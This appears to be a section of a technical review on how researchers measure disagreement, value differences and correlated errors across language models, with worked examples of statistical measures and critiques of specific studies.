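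A study would have to compare models trait by trait to connect their questionnaire answers with their behaviour. Song and colleagues' main comparison ranks values within each model, so it can't show whether the model that describes itself as most agreeable is also the most likely to give agreeable replies. Comparing models on the same replies would also remove much of the effect of wording, since every model would score the same texts. Questionnaires might do better in such a study, but it would need many more than eight models and replies that the models wrote themselves.

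## Measuring disagreement on contested questions

Besides using questionnaires in which models describe themselves, researchers can ask models about something on which informed people disagree, such as whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and compare the answers. How much disagreement they find depends on how they measure it, how they treat refusals and which questions they choose.

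### Rates, distances and spreads

The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which two models choose different options. Models can agree by chance, so studies of shared mistakes use scores that correct for this.

With repeated answers, a researcher can compare whole distributions. Suppose model A says yes to the car ban in 80% of its answers and model B in 40%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the two models:

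JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P and Q are the two models' distributions, and M is their average, which is 60% yes. With logarithms to base two, the entropy is 0.971 for M, 0.722 for A and 0.971 for B, so the divergence is about 0.125 bits. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, here 0.35, and ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no option. Raising 2 to the power of the divergence gives the effective number of distinct models, here 1.09.

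The total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Here it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so 40% of one model's answers would have to change for its shares to match the other's.

Both distances ignore the order of the options. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 1 is as far from one that always answers 2 as from one that always answers 5. For ratings and amounts, researchers therefore often measure the spread across models, usually with the standard deviation. Another choice is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median answer. Extreme values hardly affect it, but it can miss a large minority. If six models answer 3 and four answer 5, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the median absolute deviation is 0.

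### One position or several

A model may answer yes to a question every time or only 60% of the time. Measures of disagreement differ in how they treat this variation within a model, as five pairs of models show.

| First model says yes | Second model says yes | Most common answers | Chance that two single answers differ | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | same | 0% | 0 |
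| 60% | 60% | same | 48% | 0 |
| 51% | 49% | different | 50% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 40% | different | 56% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0% | different | 100% | 1 |

In the second row, the models are identical, but single answers from them conflict almost half the time. Comparing only each model's most common answer hides this conflict, and in the third row it makes a trivial difference look like full disagreement.

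A researcher can isolate the difference between two models with the same separation formula used for embeddings. For the 80% and 40% pair, two answers from the first model differ 32% of the time and two from the second differ 48% of the time, an average of 40%. Answers from different models differ 56% of the time, so subtracting the average leaves 16 percentage points. With two options, this remainder always equals the square of the gap between the models' shares, here 0.4² = 0.16.

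### Refusals, hedges and forced choices

Suppose two models receive 100 yes-or-no questions. Both answer 70, and their answers differ on 7 of those. The first model alone refuses 10 questions, the second alone refuses another 10, and both refuse the remaining 10.

| Treatment of refusals | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Drop every question with a refusal | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| Count a refusal as a third answer | 27 of 100, or 27% |
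| Force a choice, and suppose the models then differ on half of the 30 refused questions | 22 of 100, or 22% |

Dropping refusals is harmless only if the models would have disagreed as often on the questions they refused as on the ones they answered. That is unlikely when refusals cluster by topic. For example, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) reports on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Without those questions, a test would cover fewer of the sensitive topics it was meant to cover.

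Hedged answers raise a similar problem, because measured disagreement depends on whether the researcher counts them. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, a Romanian news article, describes a Washington Post test that asked chatbots about Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and her party's post-fascist past. Most gave context and a range of opinions, while Mistral's model answered that a clear break with that past would help her democratic credibility. That answer differs from most of the others if "no position" counts as an answer, but if the researcher drops hedged answers, there are almost none left to compare it with.

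A forced choice prevents a model from hedging but may misrepresent it. *AI Opinions*, a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI, asks 20 models how they would vote in the 2024 US presidential election "with ONLY the following options". Another question describes a corrupt government that peaceful protest has failed to remove. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reports that most models chose to overthrow it and seize power, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. Claude explained that it could not endorse violence and that real life would offer more options. The recorded choice makes Claude look passive, although it was objecting to the list of options.

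Models may also favour whichever option comes first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* therefore presents each pair of people, companies or countries in both orders. Its rankings leave out refusals and unreadable replies, but its data files use the label "tie" both for refusals and for pairs where the model's pick changed with the order. Any calculation of disagreement from these files should separate the two. Even a changed pick is hard to interpret, because the dashboard has only one answer per order, and a model that chose at random would also change its pick half the time.

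### How the choice of questions sets the result

Suppose two models answer 80 settled questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, and 20 contested ones. They disagree on 5% of the settled questions (4) and 60% of the contested ones (12), so they disagree on 16% of the full set. With 50 questions of each kind, the same rates would produce 32.5% disagreement overall. A single overall rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how contested the questions were.

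*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found this kind of unevenness in a small exploratory test of questions about AI strategy. Models largely agreed on which causes to prioritise, but they disagreed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about enforcing a pause in AI development.

Researchers shouldn't pick questions because the models disagreed on them and then report the disagreement rate from the same answers. Two identical models that answer yes to each question half the time will differ on about half of any set of questions. If a researcher keeps only the questions on which they differed, the rate is 100%, but it falls back to about 50% when the models answer again. Measuring the rate on new answers solves this problem, but it is better to choose questions that divide people, because that choice doesn't depend on the models.

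Presenting a question as a concrete conflict can change a model's priorities too. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models general statements about Schwartz's values, then situations where two values conflicted, such as security and personal freedom in a plan for mass surveillance. In the conflicts, conformity lost priority in nine models, while tradition and benevolence gained priority in all ten. The models also readily changed position when a prompt assigned them a side to argue. Results from neutral prompts therefore describe only a model's default position.

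### A stress test built to find disagreement

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for situations where these specifications contradict themselves or leave room for interpretation. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios, each forcing a trade-off between two values, and collected answers from twelve models. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to the Chinese news article *ChatGPT、豆包集体翻车* (Sina, 2026).

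The values came from a list of about 3,300 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, including "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automatic grader scored how strongly each answer expressed each of the two values, according to *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, which reanalysed 43,960 of the questions. Two models can therefore disagree without giving opposite answers, for example if one puts more weight on honesty and the other on kindness.

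Models violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement as in the others. Developers can thus use disagreement to find passages in the specifications that need clarifying. Some of the link may be automatic, though, because a model that breaks a rule will usually answer differently from one that follows it.

The study also found that model families differ systematically in which values they put first, even though developers train their models towards similar goals. This is good evidence that the models differ when values conflict, but it doesn't show how often they would disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a trade-off. The list of values may also be incomplete, since it came from one developer's model.

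The reanalysis tested whether a ranking of each model's values predicts its behaviour on other questions. The ranking did so only some of the time. The reanalysis also had to correct for questions whose wording favoured one of the two values.

Models from the same developer can take different positions. When The Decoder ran CivAI's question about a favourite person ten times, nearly every model picked Mahatma Gandhi over four technology executives. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, whose company made them, but the older Grok 3 picked Gandhi.

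### Legal judgments

Studies that compare models with people have found more agreement. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six developers to name a legally reasonable amount in 25 situations, for example how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question 20 times with only a number. About half of the 500 people in the study also gave a reasonable amount, and the rest gave an ideal one.

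On the landlord question, the models almost always answered 24 hours, treating "reasonable notice" as a fixed number even though the law sets none for a standard like this. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions.

The models' answers didn't always vary less than people's. Patel and colleagues report median absolute deviations for 22 of the questions, and the models' deviation was smaller than people's for 13, equal for 4 and larger for 5. For the number of days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the deviation was 60 days for models and 8 for people. The median answers were also far apart, at 90 days for models and 10 for people.

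These figures pool the answers from all the models. When the pooled answers are nearly all the same, as with the landlord's notice, the models must agree. But the wide spread on detention could come from differences between the models or from variation within each one.

Pooling also makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are, because 20 answers from one model aren't 20 independent opinions. Missing answers are also a concern. The researchers removed unusable replies and outliers, which left only 392 of the 520 model answers to the question of how long someone may take to accept a business contract.

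### Ownership intuitions

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, used a task that allows partial agreement. They asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points of ownership among the claimants in 42 disputes, such as one in which a person forges a sword from someone else's iron. They discarded failed attempts and collected five valid answers per dispute from each configuration.

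They defined similarity as 1 minus the average total variation distance. If one answer gives the swordsmith 70 points and another gives 14, the distance is 0.56 and the similarity is 0.44.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.700 |
| A person and a model | 0.698 |
| Two models | 0.829 |

The models are closer to one another than people are, and they don't reproduce the way people divide. Looking only at the first two rows would overstate how well models represent people, because a model is about as close to a person as another person is. In the sword dispute, people formed two groups, centred on 14 and 70 points for the smith, while the models' answers clustered at 70. When a couple disputed a shared tent, one group of people split it almost equally and another gave it all to the buyer. The models fell between the two groups, giving the buyer 70 points.

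People formed distinct groups like these in 14 of the 42 disputes. The models didn't split into groups in any of those 14, and in 11 of them they converged on a single judgment. The models split into groups in five other disputes. In one of these, a wave carried off a piece of amber before the person who had uncovered it could pick it up, and someone else found it later. People mostly gave the finder all 100 points, while the models divided into groups centred on 40 and 70.

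Models can also agree with one another but disagree with people. When someone had lived in and repaired another person's cottage for years, people and models each reached a consensus, but people gave the original owner 89 points and the models gave 45.

The similarity of 0.829 is based on each model's average over five answers, and averaging can make models look more alike than their individual answers are. Suppose two models each give the smith all the points in half of their answers and none in the other half. Both average 50, so the distance between the averages is 0, but if you pick one answer from each model, the two will be opposites half the time. Averaging can't make models look less alike, because the distance between two averages can't exceed the average distance between the individual answers. People answered only once, so their answers weren't averaged in this way.

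Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all 120 individual sets of model answers, leaving out pairs from the same model. Different models were still significantly more similar to each other than different people were, so averaging doesn't explain the result.

The distance between answers from different models was about 1.8 times the distance between repeated answers from one model. The two distances would be about equal if all the models had the same distribution of answers. The models therefore have distinguishable positions, though these lie closer together than people's do. Some of the distance between models may come from temperature and reasoning effort, which varied between configurations.

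Models also tended to compromise within each answer. On a scale where 0 means one claimant gets everything and 1 means an equal split, their answers averaged 0.79 and people's averaged 0.51. A model that always splits an object equally gives each claimant the same average share as a population in which half the people favour each claimant, but its answers match neither group's view.

### Rankings of people, companies and countries

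Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) built the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which is based on models' choices between two options, such as which of two people they trust more or which of two countries should gain influence. The choices are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means the model is expected to choose the higher-rated option 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The researchers report "clear differences in who AIs favor".

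Such rankings alone don't show how far models agree. If a list includes both widely admired and widely condemned people, the rankings from any two models will probably correlate strongly, just as the settled questions lowered the disagreement rate earlier. Two models could also rank everyone in the same order even though one almost always chooses the higher-ranked person and the other chooses almost at random.

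The models' choices within individual pairs would be more informative. A researcher could take the pairs on which people are divided, keep those where each model picks the same option in both orders, and calculate how often the models' picks differ. The researcher should also report the share of pairs dropped because a model refused or changed its pick with the order, since the models' positions may be least settled on those pairs.

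## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

When questions have right answers, two good models agree mostly because both are right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, both must be right on at least 80%, however different their weaknesses are. Raw agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether one model could catch the other's mistakes. Measures of error correlation compare how much the models' mistakes overlap with how much they would overlap by chance. These measures need an answer key but no embeddings, which is useful because similarity between two models' text doesn't reliably show whether they fail on the same questions.

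### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with four options. Both are right on 84 and both are wrong on 4. Only the first is right on 6, and only the second is right on the other 6. Both models have an accuracy of 90%. If we record only whether each answer is right or wrong, they agree on 88 questions.

If their errors were independent, two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree this often:

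chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Here they add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree on only half the questions by chance, so 88% agreement between them would be much more surprising.

Cohen's kappa expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

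κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example it is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

The same formula gives a very different result when applied to the chosen options (A, B, C or D) instead of to right and wrong. Suppose the two models chose the same wrong option on 3 of the 4 questions they both missed, so that they gave the same answer to 87 questions. If each letter is correct equally often, chance agreement on letters is about 25%, and kappa is 0.62/0.75, or 0.83. Kappa is this high mostly because both models were right on most questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore distinguish ordinary kappa, which doesn't adjust for accuracy, from error consistency, which is kappa applied to right and wrong.

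Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though a user who saw both would at least know that something was wrong.

### Identical wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) take only the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the models give the same wrong answer. In the example, they do so on 3 out of 4 such questions, or 75%. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time.

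They applied this to two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face for open models and the other by Stanford's HELM project.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, as expected, since one builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

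Random choice sets a low baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option on each question attracts 75% of the wrong answers, and the other two attract 12.5% each. When both are wrong, two models whose errors are otherwise unrelated would then choose the same option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that some may be closer to correct than others.

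### Using the models' probabilities

Two models can choose different options even when they assign almost the same probabilities. For example, one might give two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, while the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Goel and colleagues therefore use the probabilities in a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, the calculation multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, and then it averages over questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the right option its average probability, p̄, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

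chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(K − 1)

K is the number of options. CAPA then uses the kappa formula. If each model in the 100-question example puts all its probability on the option it chose, observed agreement is 0.87, chance agreement is 0.813 and CAPA is 0.30. This is slightly below the error consistency of 0.33 because the two models gave different wrong answers to one question.

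CAPA measures the similarity of answers drawn from the models, which isn't quite the same as the similarity of the models. Suppose two identical copies of a model give the right option probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4 on every two-option question. Observed agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. CAPA is 0 even though the models are identical because their mistakes would be independent if each drew its answers at random.

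### When every model fails

With more than two models, the worst case is that all of them fail on the same item. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani and colleagues, introduced a measure of this called outcome homogenization. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe that 2022 paper as measuring how far separate systems exclude the same individuals. A simple way to score it is a ratio:

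joint failure ratio = observed rate at which all models fail / product of their individual failure rates

In the 100-question example, both models fail on 4% of questions. Independence predicts 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the ratio is 4.

The ratio can become very large when there are many models, because the expected rate shrinks quickly with each added model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picks a model at random, uses it to rank applicants' résumés and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, that share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so the ratio is more than 60. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview.

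An effective number of firms is easier to interpret here. Because 0.75 to the power 5.6 is 0.20, applying to these 20 firms gives an applicant about the same chance of an interview as applying to five or six unrelated ones. Some of the shared rejections may be justified, since some résumés are a poor match for the job.

### Do more capable models err more alike?

Both studies of multiple-choice questions found that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicted that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so 74% of the time. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 percentage points. Sharing a developer added 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture, which they could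 check only on Hugging Face, added 8. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that similarity between related models wouldn't inflate the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. The rise was steeper for models trained to follow instructions than for base models. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but the Jensen–Shannon distance stayed flat and noisy.

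Errors in the answer key could produce part of this trend, because they make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes of better models. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two good models both give the true answer to all 30. These count as identical mistakes. If both models are also wrong on 30 other questions and match on a third of those, their rate of identical wrong answers is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Two weak models that are both wrong on 400 other questions, and also match on a third of them, would have a rate of only about 38%, even if they too gave the true answer to all 30 mismarked questions.

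A model grading another model's wrong answer will probably mark it as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, whatever the reason for the shared mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

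### Questions that are hard for everyone

Differences in question difficulty can also make models fail together, even when their errors are otherwise independent. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models are right on every easy question and on 60% of the hard ones, and their errors on the hard ones are independent. Both have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the hard ones, which makes 76% overall. The table compares two null models, one that uses only the accuracies and one that also uses which questions are hard.

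| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0 |
| Joint failure ratio | 2 | 1 |

By the usual measure, the two models' errors are clearly correlated, although neither model has any tendency to copy the other's mistakes.

Difficulty can also make better models look more alike. Two weak models might find nearly everything hard, getting 40% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones. If their errors are again independent at each level of difficulty, their kappa is only 0.01. The strong pair's kappa is higher, at 0.25, only because their accuracy differs more between easy and hard questions.

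Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains the trend by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level, apart from a slight rise for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty isn't the explanation. The check is useful but incomplete, because questions that equally many models miss may still differ in their wrong options. Some may have one tempting wrong option and others several plausible ones, and CAPA counts it as similarity when models choose the same tempting option.

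Researchers should correct for difficulty when they want to know whether two models share peculiar weaknesses, but not when they want the second model to check the first. In the example, all of the first model's mistakes are on hard questions, where the second model is wrong 40% of the time. The second model's overall error rate is half that, at 20%, and would make it look like a better checker than it is.

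Cohen and colleagues account for question difficulty in their baseline. If a training method fails on a particular input with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples of data all fail on it with probability qᵏ. In the example, this probability for two models is 0 on each easy question and 0.16 on each hard one. The average is 8%, which matches the actual rate of shared failures, whereas squaring the average failure rate gives 4%. Nobody can retrain a commercial language model many times to find q for each question, so for such models this baseline is mostly useful as a guide to what the null should account for.

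The analysis also separates two reasons why models fail together. If the training data contain nothing about a rare group of people, retraining on the same data won't help, because every version lacks the same information. If the failure instead comes from random choices during training, training several versions can help, since some will probably get the case right.

The opposite worry to models failing together is multiplicity, where equally accurate models give conflicting decisions about the same person. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) present the two as alternatives in their title, *Monoculture or multiplicity: Which is it?* In the example with easy and hard questions, one pair of models shows both. The two models fail together twice as often as their accuracies predict, yet on 24% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. If a person's case is hard, one model may reject it while the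 other accepts it, and there is a 16% chance that both are wrong.

### Changing the null model

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much difficulty matters in real data. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

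P(right) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how strongly ability matters for that item. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With a = 1, a model of ability 0.5 has a 93% chance of answering an item with d = 1 correctly and a 31% chance for an item with d = −1.

A model's residual on an item is its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus this probability. If a model had a 31% chance of getting an item right and did so, its residual is 0.69. If two models' residuals correlate positively across items, the models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict.

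Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty of a wrong option reflects how tempting it is. They analysed 72 language models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They used four null models: the two from the earlier studies, an item response model with equal difficulty for all items, and one with a separate difficulty for each item. Correlation between language models was substantial under the first three. It shrank sharply under the fourth, and for some pairs of language models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when they treated each question as one item.

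Fitting a separate difficulty to each item makes the residuals on that item roughly cancel out across models. As with the centred personality scores, this alone pushes the average correlation slightly below zero, to about −0.014 for 72 models. The slightly negative values are therefore not evidence that models avoid one another's mistakes.

Jo and colleagues prove that the correlation need not settle above zero as one adds realistic detail to the null model. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes all the language models independent. The proof gives every item a hidden type that records exactly which models get it right. With two models there are four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right and only the second right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so no correlation is left to explain. But this null model removes the correlation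 only by relabelling it as a property of the questions.

A second theorem shows that if a sequence of increasingly flexible null models fits the data more and more closely, the remaining correlation between any two language models goes to zero. The same happened in practice when the null model allowed for up to 64 kinds of ability instead of one. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence if the null model was flexible enough to fit any pattern in the data.

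### Changing the set of models

Test questions don't usually come with difficulty ratings, so researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. This can hide shared mistakes when the models are alike. If ten identical models take a test, they all get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. An item response model will rate the first group as very easy and the second as very hard, and no correlation between the models' mistakes will remain after adjusting for difficulty.

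Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should share many of their errors. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlations looked like noise. The correlation between the forests became visible as they added two other kinds of model and then 25 artificial ones that succeed at random. OpenAI's models on HELM also seemed unrelated until the analysis included models from other companies.

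However, adding models doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. Models that succeed at random are equally likely to get any question right, so including many of them may make the estimated difficulties too similar. Real differences in difficulty could then be mistaken for correlation between the other models.

The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean that the models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so similar that the method can't detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues don't settle which. They favour adding more varied models. At one point they describe HELM as containing only closed models, but the leaderboard also includes open ones such as Meta's Llama.

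The Hugging Face result was clearer. With two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. Specialisation, for example in maths or reading, didn't explain the clusters, which seemed to follow who contributed a model, which family it belongs to and how its developers built it. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared behaviour is real, since a null model that explained it away would obscure what they wanted to measure. Their evidence is a visual comparison of plots, which mainly shows that related models resemble each other and doesn't establish that unrelated models from rival companies do.

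Their guidelines follow from these results. Researchers should first choose varied and representative models and questions, and decide from theory which effects the null model may account for. If they want to detect shared training data, for instance, the null model shouldn't account for its effects. They should then repeat the analysis with every null model they consider reasonable. If the conclusion changes, they should look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did with the clusters, instead of reporting the version they prefer.

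### Errors in forecasts

Forecast errors have a size and a direction, which might seem to avoid the problems of right-or-wrong scoring. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

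The models may have read about some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed questions on which all three models were correct and gave a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. On the remaining 414 questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 before, so obvious leakage doesn't explain the result. But the filter keeps questions where only one or two models knew the outcome, and it discards questions that were easy to forecast. Using only questions settled after the models' training data ended would be a cleaner test.

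Shared surprise is a more serious problem. Two forecasters' errors correlate even if the forecasters have nothing in common, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. For example, if both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Imagine two people who answer each question with a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose half the questions turn out yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each person's random forecasts have a variance of 1/12. The correlation of their errors is

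0.25 / (0.25 + 1/12) = 0.75

If only 30% of the questions turn out yes, the correlation is still 0.72. Two people guessing at random would therefore get almost the same correlation as the three language models. The models forecast much better than that, so random guessing isn't a realistic null for them, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.77 is not enough to establish a shared way of thinking.

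Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from another study. Human forecasters answering the same 568 questions would be surprised by the same outcomes too. A fair comparison would use the same formula to calculate the correlations between their forecasts on these questions.

A researcher could remove the surprise by analysing questions that resolved yes separately from those that resolved no. Within each group the outcome is constant, so the errors correlate exactly as much as the forecasts do, and the two random guessers would have a correlation of about 0. Even then, models may agree because they have the same good information. Subtracting the human community's forecast, made at the same time and with the same information, would help to isolate the errors that models share with one another but not with people.

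All three models in the study overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a simpler sign of a shared error. The correlation doesn't reflect this because each model's average error is subtracted before it is calculated.

A similar problem affects Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings. They subtracted a person's rating from each of 20 models' ratings and found that the resulting errors correlated at about 0.65. Any quirk in the person's rating affects every model's error, so such quirks may explain part of the correlation.

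### Errors in estimates

This problem affects estimates of fixed quantities less, because the true value doesn't depend on chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that few people know. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 across the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to those questions and after removing the models' shared tendency to err more at some magnitudes than others.

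These models tended to miss in the same direction, which difficulty alone can't explain. A hard question makes errors larger, but if the models erred independently, some would guess too high and others too low, and the correlation would be near zero. Mistakes in the answer key could also make the errors correlate, since a wrong key shifts every model's error by the same amount. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the average error by only about 5%.

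Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, so choosing models from different companies would not have removed the shared error. Repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average, so averaging them reduces the scatter but leaves the error the model shares with the others.

The correlation also sets a limit on what averaging can achieve. If M models have equally large errors and every pair correlates at ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

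effective number of models = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With 15 models and a correlation of 0.65, the effective number is 1.5. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.65, or 1.54.

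## Reading studies that reach opposite conclusions

The same test results can make models' errors look strongly correlated or nearly independent, depending on the null model. Most conflicts between studies of model diversity come from a choice of this kind. A reader can usually find it by asking five questions in order:

1. What varied? The score may measure wording, content, stance or errors, whatever the study's title suggests. Failed answers may also have counted as variety.
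2. Does the figure describe variation within one model, differences between models, or the pool?
3. What did the researchers compare it with? A similarity score can look high next to answers on unrelated topics and ordinary next to different ideas on the same topic.
4. Which prompts and models did they choose, and did they choose them before seeing the answers?
5. Does an average hide a tail of rare answers?

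Asking the questions in this order saves work. If one study scored phrasing and the other scored mistakes, their results don't conflict, so the reader doesn't need to compare their null models. The table applies the questions to some of the conflicts described so far.

| Question | One finding | Apparent opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karouzos and colleagues: post-training reduces variety | Shypula and colleagues: post-training increases it | Meaning of all answers; number of different programs that work |
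| 2 | Karouzos and colleagues: reasoning hardly affects variety | Parikh: reasoning makes answers more conventional | Variation within a model; closeness to other models |
| 3 | *Do LLMs Have Values?*: models form a tight group | Shao and colleagues: models differ on 19 of 20 traits | Comparison with people; comparison with repeated runs |
| 3 | Kim and colleagues: models share many errors | Jo and colleagues: most of the correlation can disappear | Null without question difficulty; null with it |
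| 4 | *Stress-Testing Model Specs*: model families differ systematically | Xiao and colleagues: models are more alike than people | Scenarios built to force a trade-off; a set of ownership disputes |
| 5 | *Artificial Hivemind*: two clusters of metaphors | Schaeffer and colleagues: one dominant idea and many rare ones | A two-dimensional plot; a count of ideas |

Even when a difference between two studies explains why they disagree, one of them may still be wrong. For example, the description of two clusters in the last row doesn't fit the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained. If two studies match on all five questions and still disagree, the best test is to apply both studies' scores to the same texts.

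### Easy to identify, yet nearly the same

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about how similar GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are. *Artificial Hivemind* found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between the two models' answers, close to the highest for any pair. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that told the same two models apart 97.2% of the time.

Sun and colleagues gave five assistants the same requests, so the topic of an answer couldn't reveal its source. They collected 11,000 answers from each assistant. They then fine-tuned an existing embedding network to identify which assistant wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on the rest.

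GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were the hardest of the ten pairs to tell apart, and accuracy for the other nine ranged from 97.7% to 99.9%. So both methods place these two models among the closest, but they suggest very different degrees of similarity.

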